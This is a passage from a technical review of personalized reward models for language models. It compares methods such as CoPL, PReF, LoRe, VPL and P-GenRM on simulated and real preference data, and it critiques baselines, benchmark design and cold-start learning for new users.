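The oracle's results show that misidentifying users' groups cannot explain most of the text model's errors. With two groups, CoPL is 0.7 points below the oracle, and the oracle still gets more than a third of the pairs wrong. With four groups, CoPL is slightly better than the oracle. This is possible because the oracle uses a separately trained model for each group, whereas CoPL's shared adapter can learn from all users' choices.

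But the first two columns of results come from different tests, and the graph's test is easier. All members of a group make the same choice on a given pair, so the graph can do well by copying another member's answer. In both versions, each survey pair has about 1.5 judgments from each group. If the judgments are spread at random, there is a 79% chance that at least one member of the user's group has judged the pair. Copying that answer and guessing on the other 21% would give an accuracy of about 89%, close to what the graph achieved. Copying the right answers still requires finding users with the same tastes, and the graph's results show that 8 or 16 choices per user can be enough for that.

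Copying would work even if a coin toss, rather than the text, had decided which response each group preferred in every pair. The graph could still reach 89% on the survey responses, but no text model could beat 50% on new pairs. The gap between 85% and 64% may therefore exist because the text model misses qualities in the responses, or because the ratings behind the choices are partly arbitrary.

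Replacing Gemma 2B with the larger Gemma 7B raised the oracle's score from 64.5% to 66.8% with two groups and from 61.5% to 62.2% with four. CoPL gained at most 0.3 points in the versions with a fixed number of choices per user. *CoPL* suggests that models with more than 30 billion parameters might do better but leaves this to future work.

Another experiment used the graph to predict the choices that users had not made, then trained the text model on these predictions, which gave it far more data. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.8% to 62.8% with two groups and from 62.6% to 62.3% with four. Training a separate text model for each of a few users on the predicted choices gave 58.1% and 55.3%, well below the oracle. About one in seven predicted choices is wrong in the two-group version, and *CoPL* attributes the poor results to these errors.

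Identifying users still matters, especially when there are more groups. Replacing the graph's user embeddings with freely learned ones lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 62.1% with two groups and from 62.6% to 56.8% with four, which is barely better than the pooled model. Removing the experts, the adapters that CoPL selects for each user, lowered accuracy by at most about 1.4 points. So CoPL needs the graph to tell users apart, but once it has, the main difficulty in this simulation is predicting choices from the text.

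PersonalLLM is an exception, since several methods there predict more than 90% of choices on new prompts. Each pair contains a user's favorite and least favorite of eight responses, so the differences are large. The judges are also neural networks that compute scores from the text, much like the models used to predict the users' choices.

### Language models playing people

For the Attributes data, Shenfeld and colleagues listed seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise, formal and informal, or polite and rude. Choosing two of the seven pairs and one trait from each gives 84 users. For every user, GPT-4o judged two responses to each of the same 100 prompts, with an instruction to prefer that user's two traits. The researchers had generated the two responses to show contrasting traits. They presented each pair of responses in both orders and averaged GPT-4o's answers to cancel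 out any bias toward the first response.

Their relabeled PRISM data uses subtler descriptions, which include a participant's age, occupation, values and stated wishes for a chatbot. The researchers kept prompts on controversial subjects, took one response from the original data, and had another language model revise it to suit a randomly chosen participant. Both datasets therefore probably contain more disagreement than ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

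With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF was already 10–15% better than the pooled model on a measure of ranking quality on both datasets. On Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the basis functions had picked up the planted traits. For each of the main directions in which the learned values varied, they showed GPT-4 the responses at the two ends and asked it for a label. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the planted traits.

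The same paper compares three methods on Attributes after different numbers of answers from new users.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The text calls them AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The caption calls them win rates, how often a judge preferred the personalized response to the original model's. Either way, chance is 50% and the methods rank in the same order, but only a win rate would show that personalization improved the responses themselves. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) argues that ranking accuracy is often a poor guide to whether responses improve. In its tests of the whole process, a simple baseline that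 relies on examples in the prompt outperformed published personalization methods.

VPL does well in this table, but in most other tests it is no better than the pooled model. On UltraFeedback-P with Gemma 2B, it scored 61.1% with two groups and 56.0% with four, while the pooled model scored 61.8% and 56.2%. Its largest gain over the pooled model on that dataset was with Gemma 7B and four groups, where it scored 58.9% against 56.8%.

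This is partly because UltraFeedback-P leaves little to gain. With two groups and Gemma 2B, even the oracle is only 2.7 points better than the pooled model. The Attributes responses differ in length, tone and politeness, which a language model can detect easily, and opposite traits produce opposite choices.

The task of VPL's encoder is also easier on Attributes because all the users judge the same 100 pairs. *CoPL* points out that the original VPL experiments drew the comparisons that describe each user from a small fixed pool. In CoPL's simulation, almost every user judges different pairs, so the encoder has to learn which choices indicate which taste from thousands of combinations.

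A third possibility is posterior collapse. The VRF paper, citing other work, says this affects VPL when users provide little feedback. VPL's training objective penalizes any difference between a user's distribution and the prior. If using a user's few choices improves the predictions by less than this penalty, the best solution is to give everyone roughly the same distribution, and VPL then behaves like a pooled model. Tuning also differed. Shenfeld and colleagues gave every method eight tuning runs, and CoPL tried four learning rates for its competitors. No experiment has separated these causes.

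### Penalties, starting points and rank

In the Netflix Prize, regularization kept the estimates for people with few ratings close to a default. The simulations support using it but provide less evidence about how strong it should be.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained each version of PReF ten times. Results varied more from run to run when they removed either the penalty on user embeddings or the initialization from singular value decomposition. These experiments compare one penalty with none, so they don't test whether users with less data need a stronger penalty relative to the evidence from their choices.

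The VRF experiments compared penalty strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Accuracy was highest at 0.001 on all the datasets tested and lower at both extremes. The choice of prior mattered more than the penalty's strength. VRF's prior is a mixture of the shared curves, so the penalty pulls users toward common types of taste. Replacing this prior with a single bell curve centered on zero lowered accuracy on the most diverse PersonalLLM users from 95.3% to 91.7%, below the 93.3% reached with no penalty.

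This result fits the simulation's design. With ten types of user, hardly anyone is near the overall average, so shrinking estimates of users' tastes toward one center moves them away from the users' actual tastes. Whether a mixture is also the better prior for real people depends on whether their tastes form clusters.

The best rank (number of basis functions) was low. On relabeled PRISM, with 40 comparisons from each new user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than six basis functions. The singular values of the training table also leveled off at about six, and they suggest checking these values before training as a quick way to choose the rank. For VRF on PersonalLLM, eight basis functions worked best among the values tried, from 4 to 20, even though ten reward models had produced the choices. Some of the ten are probably too similar for a separate function to help.

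In the Netflix Prize, models of rank 200 worked well, but the average customer had rated 209 films. With a few dozen comparisons per user, each additional weight is harder to estimate. The simulations also contain only a few kinds of disagreement, so they can't show how many basis functions real users would need.

### Low rank by construction

PersonalLLM users score responses by LoRe's formula, with the ten reward models as the basis functions and weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1, as LoRe requires. The table of all users' scores therefore has a rank of at most 10. If the encoder can reproduce the ten scores, LoRe with ten basis functions can represent every user exactly. VRF has the same advantage, while PReF also allows negative weights, which these users never have.

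LoRe's high accuracy on PersonalLLM shows that the method can find a low-rank structure from 45 comparisons per user when one exists, but is not evidence that human preferences have such a structure. This limitation is greater for UltraFeedback-P, because two or four columns of ratings determine every choice.

The simulated users are also more consistent than people. In PersonalLLM and UltraFeedback-P, they apply the same weights to poems and tax questions, and they always choose the response with the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people sometimes choose the lower-scoring response, and Netflix customers were inconsistent enough to limit how accurate any prediction could be. A harder simulation would include users whose tastes depend on the subject, or who make mistakes when two responses have similar scores.

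The Attributes and relabeled PRISM data are less circular, because GPT-4o's choices need not follow from a sum of separate preferences for each trait. It might favor humor in short answers and penalize it in long ones. So the finding that about six basis functions are enough on relabeled PRISM is some evidence for low rank. However, a single language model made all the choices for 1,500 people based on short descriptions. If GPT-4o relies on a few stereotypes about age, religion or occupation, the choices will have low rank even if the tastes of the people described do not.

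## Tests on comparisons made by real people

Researchers can check a model of simulated users against the preferences they assigned to those users. They don't know real people's true preferences, so they usually test whether a per-user reward model predicts people's held-out choices better than a pooled model does. The result also depends on how well the pooled model was trained, because even a poor per-user model can beat a badly trained pooled one.

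*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) re-tested recommender methods on MovieLens 10M, a standard set of ten million film ratings on which papers had reported progress for five years. With careful setup, plain matrix factorization beat the reported results of every newer method. The earlier papers had compared their methods with poorly tuned versions of it. On the Netflix Prize data, simple methods reached their full accuracy only after a great deal of work by many teams.

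Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, including nearest-neighbor methods, often outperformed six of the seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

### Reddit summaries and PRISM

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two collections of real comparisons. In the first, workers read Reddit posts and chose the better of two summaries. Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers who had made at least 50 comparisons each. They trained the basis functions on 20 of these workers and treated the other 20 as new users, learning each one's weights from 50 comparisons. The second collection was the original PRISM data, without the simulated choices that PReF needed. It covered 1,286 people, half seen in training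 and half unseen, with about four comparisons per person to learn from.

The table shows accuracy on held-out choices, averaged over seen and unseen users.

| Method | Reddit, 100 comparisons per seen worker | Reddit, 150 per seen worker | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not retrained | 56.8% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Pooled model | 60.0% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 62.9% | 63.1% | 61.4% |
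| PAL | 64.5% | 64.1% | 64.9% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 66.5% | 71.0% |

On Reddit, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 5.6 points to 2.8 when each seen worker contributed 50 more comparisons. LoRe gained 0.9 points from the extra data and the pooled model gained 3.7, so the pooled model was probably still short of data. The workers had labeled about 4,000 pairs each on average, half of them set aside for training, so roughly 40,000 comparisons were available for the 20 seen workers. The larger of the two experiments used 3,000. Two experiments are too few to establish a trend, but the gap could be much smaller, or gone, with all the data.

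The pooled model also had more parameters than training comparisons. It is a linear layer on embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and with 3,000 comparisons such a layer can usually reproduce every training choice. Its accuracy on new pairs then depends heavily on regularization and on when training stops, details that Rendle, Zhang and Koren found researchers neglect in baselines. The same is true for PRISM, where the seen users supplied about 2,500 comparisons. VPL and PAL again ran with mostly their original settings.

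On PRISM, LoRe's lead is much larger, at 8.5 points. Oddly, LoRe was equally accurate for seen and unseen users, at 71.0%, while the pooled model dropped from 64.0% to 61.0% and PAL from 70.8% to 59.0%. The data-preparation bug that Eldagla and colleagues reported is another reason to doubt the 71%, as is their failure to find a reliable gain from personalization on this dataset.

### What four choices can reveal

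Whether four comparisons could tell a model enough about someone to raise its accuracy by 8.5 points depends on how people differ. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, who prefer the same response in three pairs out of four and opposite responses in the fourth. Everyone follows their type's preference 70% of the time. A pooled model is right 70% of the time where the types agree and 50% where they don't, or 65% overall. Knowing everyone's type would raise this by 5 points, to 70%.

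On average, only one of a person's four choices involves a pair on which the types differ, and that choice indicates the wrong type 30% of the time. The best guess of the person's type from all four choices is right 64% of the time. Accuracy rises from 65% to 66.4%.

If the types instead disagree about 60% of pairs and people follow their type's preference 80% of the time, the pooled model's accuracy is 62%, close to the earlier figure. But four choices now identify a person's type in 84% of cases, which raises accuracy to 74%. So a gain as large as LoRe's is possible if people fall into very few groups with sharply opposed preferences. If tastes vary along several independent dimensions, four choices give less information about each one.

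To show how much of a gain is personal, a simple control would give each user somebody else's weights after training and measure accuracy again. If Gwen's choices are as easy to predict with Hugo's weights as with her own, the gain came from somewhere else, such as a better fit of the shared part. Bose and colleagues do not report this control for LoRe. They do show that accuracy for unseen users rose steadily as those users supplied more examples. The basis functions stay fixed at that stage, so the improvement must come from the weights. But it may not be personal, because even if everyone had the same taste, more examples would move each user's weights toward the combination of basis functions that best predicts people in general.

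Eldagla and colleagues ran a test close to this control by setting all personal deviations to zero, but they used only one frozen encoder.

### A benchmark filtered for disagreement

Most people's choices in an ordinary dataset may be too similar for personalization to matter. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) therefore built a benchmark from the parts of two datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, where personalization is most likely to help. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and pick the better answer.

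They kept users with at least five comparisons, then had GPT-4o-mini rate how much a good answer to each question would depend on who was asking. Finally, they kept only response pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, with 1,338 pairs. PRISM contributed 723 users and 16,705 pairs. Many of the PRISM pairs overlap, because participants rated several responses at once and every combination became a pair.

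The last filter makes the benchmark hard for language models by design. When judges split on a pair, many of them must be wrong, so a judge given no information about the user will score close to 50%. Judges may also split because the two responses are about equally good, and then the user's choice may have been close to arbitrary.

Ryan and colleagues also introduced SynthesizeMe, a method that writes a persona, or short description, of each user. A language model first predicts which response the user chose in each of several earlier comparisons and explains its prediction. The program discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions, repeats this process with ten random subsets of the comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some held-back choices. The model uses that set to write the persona. The program then picks the most informative earlier comparisons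 and puts them in a judge's prompt with the persona.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a network to predict further choices from the embeddings of earlier ones.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
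| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The pooled model beat every existing personalized reward model by at least 6 points on pairs that Ryan and colleagues had selected to favor personalization. Adding personas to the pooled model improved its results slightly in three of six tests, but each improvement was within the margin of error, which is about 5 points either way for Chatbot Arena.

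This comparison has the opposite fault to LoRe's, because it favors the pooled model. The pooled model needs no history for each user, so it trained on the unfiltered datasets. The version with personas drew its training data from the same source, with 23,025 entries from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. Only 23 of the filtered Chatbot Arena users were in the training group, which is very few for learning how tastes vary. VPL or PAL might do better with as much data as the pooled model had. But on present evidence, a developer with that much data would have little reason to choose either over the pooled model.

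### Rubrics and similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method from Alibaba, has since beaten the pooled model on the same benchmark. It trains a language model to write a scoring rubric for each user and question before it scores the responses. The model reads three of the user's earlier choices, describes what the user seems to want, and lists criteria with weights. For one PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, the rubric gave 30 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 15 to clear writing. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral acts, the model added a criterion for openness to several viewpoints, worth 15 points. LoRe instead uses the same weights for every question a user asks.

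OpenAI's o3 model wrote the first training examples, and Zhang and colleagues kept those that passed their filter. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained earned 1 point for scoring the user's chosen response higher and up to half a point for a rubric that covered preferences the user had stated or another model had inferred. The last stage of training focused on difficult pairs.

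The 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM reached 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled model. After training on o3's examples alone, it scored 66.8% and 57.1%, below the pooled model on both, so reinforcement learning accounts for the lead. The pooled model got no comparable training, so part of the difference may come from P-GenRM being better at judging responses in general.

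P-GenRM can also ask similar users, as GroupLens did. It turns the written description of each user's preferences into an embedding, sorts these embeddings into 50 clusters, and looks for the nearest users in the same cluster. GroupLens needed neighbors who had already rated the article. Here, no neighbor has seen the response. The model reads a neighbor's earlier choices and scores the response as that person might, which gets around the lack of overlap but replaces actual ratings with the model's guesses. The final score is

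(average score from the user's own choices) + (average score from the neighbors' choices).

The neighbors together get the same weight as the user, regardless of how many there are or how closely they resemble the user. GroupLens instead weighted each neighbor by how strongly their ratings correlated with the reader's.

P-GenRM's first average can also contain many scores, because the model writes a different rubric each time it runs. Averaging over several rubrics reduces random error, much as blending did in the Netflix Prize, without using other users' data. We therefore have to compare settings with the same total number of scores to measure what the neighbors add.

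| Scores from the user's own choices | Scores from neighbors | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Replacing half of the user's own scores with neighbors' scores adds at most 0.4 points when there are 8 scores in total. With 16 scores, it adds 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 0.8 on PRISM, but with 32 it lowers the result by 3 points on both. The standard errors are 1.4 to 1.9 points for Chatbot Arena and 0.6 to 0.9 for PRISM, so the small gains could be due to chance. Using 32 of the user's own scores instead of one adds 2.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 on PRISM, which is most of the 3-point improvement that Zhang and colleagues report for the full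 procedure. The main benefit of including neighbors is that 24 mixed scores do about as well as 32 of the user's own, which saves some computation.

Another experiment, which varies the number of clusters, shows a larger gain when neighbors are added, but part of the gain comes from averaging several of the user's own scores. Accuracy on PRISM rises from 65.3% with no clusters to 67.5% with 50. The model with no clusters uses a single score, while the others average eight of the user's own scores and four from neighbors. Averaging eight scores without neighbors already gives 65.8%.

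The last row of the table comes closest to the swap control. When the model scores responses using eight neighbors' choices and ignores the user's own, accuracy is 6.7 points lower on Chatbot Arena and 8.1 points lower on PRISM than with eight scores based on the user's choices. These neighbors are the most similar people the program could find, so P-GenRM learns something from a person's own choices that it doesn't get from similar people. That could be a lasting taste, or just what the person wants in the current conversation, because the earlier choices can include turns from it. Those turns are a good guide to what the person wants next, but may not help predict their taste in other things, such as poems.

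P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena is 59.8% with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three, and 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it takes at least three choices to show a consistent pattern. With one or two, P-GenRM is less accurate than the pooled model. Matrix factorization avoids this problem by shrinking the estimates for people with little data toward a default, but P-GenRM has no similar way to fall back on the average user.

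Another result from this work supports personalization for unusual users. On PRISM, Zhang and colleagues computed accuracy for each cluster of users, which ranged from 18 to 930 examples, and averaged the clusters with equal weight. This lowered the score of a pooled 70-billion-parameter model from 63.4% overall to 60.6%, while the small P-GenRM model stayed at 65.2%. The pooled model apparently does worse in the smaller clusters. But the clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions of users, so grouping people another way might give a different result.

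### Responses written to a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the noise in people's choices by using responses written for the benchmark. It starts from 2,830 questions on Stack Exchange sites whose askers had explained in detail what they wanted to know. The rubrics are based on these explanations and list the points that a good answer for that person would cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response to satisfy each rubric and another to avoid it. Five annotators rated every response, but the askers never compared the two, so the benchmark tests whether a model can work out what somebody needs and does not record which answers they prefer.

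The annotators gave the first kind of response about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the rubric and the second kind about 1.5. They also rated the second kind 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues describe the two as equal in general quality. This difference in helpfulness may be why models do well without knowing anything about the asker. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was right in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. When given the rubric, it was right in at least 97.8% of cases.

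Adding the asker's earlier questions to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. Training a second model to predict the rubric from those questions, then adding only the predicted rubric to the prompt, worked better.

The benchmark has only one question per person, so LoRe and PAL could not learn each person's weights in the usual way. Ma and colleagues adapted PAL to predict the weights from a written profile. We can learn little about collaborative filtering from this test, but the results show how a comparison with a baseline can mislead. On lifestyle questions, GPO got 66.5% right and the pooled model got 57.5% with the same 8-billion-parameter encoder. GPO saw only the question and responses, so its 9-point lead cannot come from personalization. With a smaller encoder, the pooled model led by 71.2% to 65.1%. A paper that reported only the first comparison, with profiles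 added, would have seemed to show that personal reward models work.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of the responses it helps a language model produce. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 drafts and 0.37 when it supplied the signal for further training. Accuracy on the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data correlated less strongly with response quality, at 0.14 or less. With six models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second for response quality in both tests.

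Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on questions from the same source, with three earlier interactions per user. Each reward model ranked six language models by their answers. Three language models, two of them among the six, scored the answers against rubrics to produce the reference ranking. Across three subjects, P-GenRM's average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. With six models to rank, the correlation can change only in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM was one step ahead in two subjects and one step behind in the third.

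### Twenty-eight volunteers

The point of predicting people's choices is to give them better responses, and only they can judge whether those responses suit them. Shenfeld and colleagues had people judge responses adapted with PReF. They recruited 28 volunteers and showed each of them 30 prompts with two answers per prompt. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default response and the other was a version of that response adapted to the volunteer's weights. The volunteers didn't know that the task changed halfway through.

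Participants preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The basis functions came entirely from users simulated by GPT-4o, with traits such as "formal" or "concise". They were still of some use for real people, even if the role-playing was imperfect.

The interval extends 9.6 points on each side, but it would have extended only about 4.5 if the 420 test choices had been independent. It is probably wider because the win rate varied a good deal between volunteers, so some of them may have gained nothing from the adaptation.

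The choice of baseline makes it unclear why the adapted answers won. If two thirds of the volunteers found GPT-4o's default answers too long, shortening every answer would win 67% of the comparisons without any knowledge of the individual. A second baseline could settle this, using answers adapted either to the average weights of all the volunteers or to the weights of another volunteer chosen at random. The latter is the swap control again, and with 28 people it would require a few hundred more comparisons.

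P-GenRM's test of generated responses has the same gap. After training with P-GenRM as the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.35 out of 5 for how well its responses suited the user, up from 2.95. The 70-billion-parameter version without this training scored 3.16. Three language models judged the responses. Zhang and colleagues compare the trained model only with models that had no such training, not with one trained using a pooled reward model, which might also have improved.

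### Written descriptions or vectors

SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM store what they know about a user as text, while LoRe and PReF store it as a vector of a few numbers. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, make the general case for text. A user can read a description, correct it and delete parts of it. The description also works with any language model, whereas a vector works only with the model that learned it.

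Liu and colleagues' system, AlignXplore+, writes a summary of a user's preferences and updates it with new choices, without rereading the whole history. In training, the reward for a summary is the probability that a separate language model, after reading it, gives to the user's actual choice. An early summary also receives part of the reward for later summaries built on it, so that the system learns to keep information that isn't useful yet. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 75.1% over nine benchmarks of recommendation and response choice, 4.2 points above a larger general model. The summaries also improved the results of language models other than the one used in training, by 0.8 to 8.7 points.

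A text description can carry over between models and still contain little that is specific to the person. Ryan and colleagues compared their personas with what PRISM participants had written about the kind of chatbot they wanted. GPT-4o-mini found a strong match for 56% of the personas from the largest model. When they applied the swap control by pairing each persona with a random participant's statement, it still found a match for about 47%, so most of the content in the personas seems to fit almost anyone. The largest groups of Chatbot Arena personas were similarly general, with labels such as "Analytical Depth" and "Accuracy and Precision", while only eight personas fell under humor.

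A user's earlier choices carry more information than a summary of them. With the 70-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, the judge got 56.7% right without any user information, 53.7% with only the persona, and 62.0% with only selected examples. On PRISM, Zhang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter judge got 56.2% right with a user's past choices in its prompt and 54.7% with SynthesizeMe. Ferrari Dacrema and her coauthors found a similar pattern in recommender systems, where simple baselines often beat more complex methods.

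In a preliminary test on a sample of PRISM, participants' own instructions for the chatbot improved predictions of their choices only slightly. o3 predicted 62.4% of choices without user information and 64.2% after reading the instructions. In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues generated responses from participants' own instructions, and these won 61.9% of comparisons against unpersonalized ones. Responses guided by PReF won 76.7% after five choices. A language model playing the participants judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows only that weights can outperform instructions for simulated users.

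Scoring with user vectors takes less computation. LoRe can score a response for another user with a few multiplications, while P-GenRM must write an analysis and a rubric each time. On the Chatbot Arena test questions, P-GenRM took 14 minutes on eight data-center GPUs with a single score and 23 minutes when averaging 24 scores. That is acceptable for choosing between two drafts, but may be too slow for guiding training, where a reward model may have to score millions of responses.

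The two approaches also differ in where they get information about other people. LoRe learns which preferences tend to go together from the recorded choices of many users. A language model that writes a persona relies mostly on what it learned about people from its training text, which is an advantage when no other users' choices are available. P-GenRM also uses information from other users, which added about a point on this benchmark.

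## Experiments on new users and the cold-start problem

A text encoder lets a per-user reward model score a response that nobody has read, but it provides no information about the tastes of someone who has just signed up. For language models, the cold-start problem is therefore mostly about new users. The system has to decide what to assume about them at first and how to learn their tastes from few answers.

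### Before the first answer

The simplest default is to treat a new user as the average user. The Netflix Prize model then ranks films by their offsets alone, so the films that most people like come first. Similarly, a per-user reward model that gives new users the population's average weights starts out much like a pooled model.

Personal details such as age or income can move this starting guess away from the average. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) measured how much such details help, using seven surveys in which real people chose between means of transport, cars, beers or credit cards. For each survey, they set aside 100 people, fitted a statistical model to everyone else's choices, and predicted the 100 people's choices without seeing any of their answers. One version of the model gave everybody the same starting weights, and another adjusted the weights to each person's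 details.

A new service has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo and colleagues also tried taking the starting guess from a language model, Qwen3-32B. For a survey of Swiss travelers, they gave the model a traveler's profile and asked how many francs the traveler would pay to save an hour. An answer of 30 francs means a minute is worth half a franc, which sets the weight on travel time relative to the weight on cost. These weights become the center of a bell curve, which the program updates as the traveler makes real choices.

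The table shows the percentage of choices that each starting guess predicted correctly.

| Survey | All weights centered on zero | Language model, task only | Language model, personal details | Other people's choices | Other people's choices, personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London travel | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
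| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

When other people's choices were available, personal details added 7 to 8 points for London travel and beer, about 2 for Swiss travel, and almost nothing for the rest. The London details included whether someone had a driving license and a car in the household, and the beer details included the type they usually bought. The credit-card survey recorded only age, gender and income. But details closely related to the choice did not always help. The car surveys recorded daily mileage and access to charging points, and personal details still added almost nothing.

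The language model's guess was 5 to 40 points more accurate than weights centered on zero. The zero-centered weights were a weak baseline in the two travel surveys, where they did worse than chance. Most of the benefit came from general knowledge of the task, and adding personal details lowered accuracy in four of the seven surveys.

Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people's survey answers a model needed to match the language model's guess. By log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, the guess matched a model fitted to about 6 to 40 people. By accuracy, it matched a model fitted to at most about six people in every survey except the one on beer, where the number was about 65. Its advantage over the zero-centered guess also faded quickly. In three surveys, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy.

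None of these surveys involved generated text, where the method would be harder to apply. People can say what an hour is worth in francs, but formality and detail have no such unit. The credit-card survey had the same problem because its published data disguise the real fees and rates. In that survey, the language model rated each option's desirability from −100 to 100, and personal details made its guess 3 points worse.

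### Learning from the first answers

After a new user has compared some responses, PReF and LoRe keep the basis reward functions fixed and fit only that user's weights. In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues minimize the training loss on the new user's answers alone, plus a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖² on the weights w. This is a logistic regression with one unknown per basis function, and it has no local minima that aren't global. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues use no penalty and keep the usual constraint that the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

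PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights toward zero rather than toward the average user's weights. In the earlier example with basis functions for accuracy and formality, the population's average weights were (1, 0), and the formal and casual answers differed by (0, 2). If a new user chooses the formal answer and β = 1, the fitted weights are (0, 0.52). These weights include a preference for formality but none for accuracy, because the user's choice provided no evidence about accuracy. Replacing ‖w‖² with ‖w − w̄‖², where w̄ is the average user's weights, gives (1, 0.52), which keeps the average preference for accuracy until the user's own choices contradict it.

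Simulations by Barreto and colleagues show the harm a poor default does. Their reward-feature model has the same form as PReF, and their published objective for fitting a new user has no term that pulls the weights toward the average. Each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model was not given these features. It learned 32 basis functions from other simulated raters, then fitted weights for 500 new users.

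| Answers from each newcomer | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model got 62.6% without any answers, so newcomers who had given five answers or fewer were better off with it. The jump between five and ten answers is suspiciously large compared with the steps around it. The results for one, three and five answers extend an earlier experiment, and a difference between the two sets of runs may have contributed to the jump. The figure for 30 answers is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

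The number of answers needed from a new user depends on how many kinds of user there are. If a user can like or dislike each of 13 features, there are 8,192 possible combinations, and telling them apart takes at least 13 two-way choices, even with perfect questions. Nine were enough for LoRe on PersonalLLM, but nearly all of the most diverse users in that dataset matched one of ten reward models, which four ideal questions could tell apart.

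The basis functions matter as much as the fitting. Barreto and colleagues also kept all but the last layer of their pooled model and fitted a new last layer to ten answers from each new user. This gave 62.9%, about the same as the pooled model. They suggest that features learned without distinguishing between raters don't capture how people differ.

Putting a new user's answers into a language model's prompt worked no better in these tests. With ten examples each, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the simulated users' choices at about chance. Because a preference for adverbs is unusual, Barreto and colleagues also tested a simulated user who always chose the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. For this user, Gemini predicted 63.4% of choices correctly without examples and 62.0% with ten. On the surveys of real choices, Arcanjo and colleagues found that prompting with past choices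 was never significantly better than updating an explicit starting guess, and was up to 18 points worse.

### Borrowing an embedding from similar users

*CoPL* places a newcomer without any fitting. It looks for users in the graph who chose at least one of the same responses, and takes a weighted average of their embeddings. The weight of neighbor u is proportional to exp(γᵤ/κ), where

γᵤ = Σ log P(the newcomer's choice, according to u's scores)

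and κ is a constant. The sum runs over all the newcomer's answers, including pairs that the neighbor never judged, because the graph model can predict the neighbor's choice on those.

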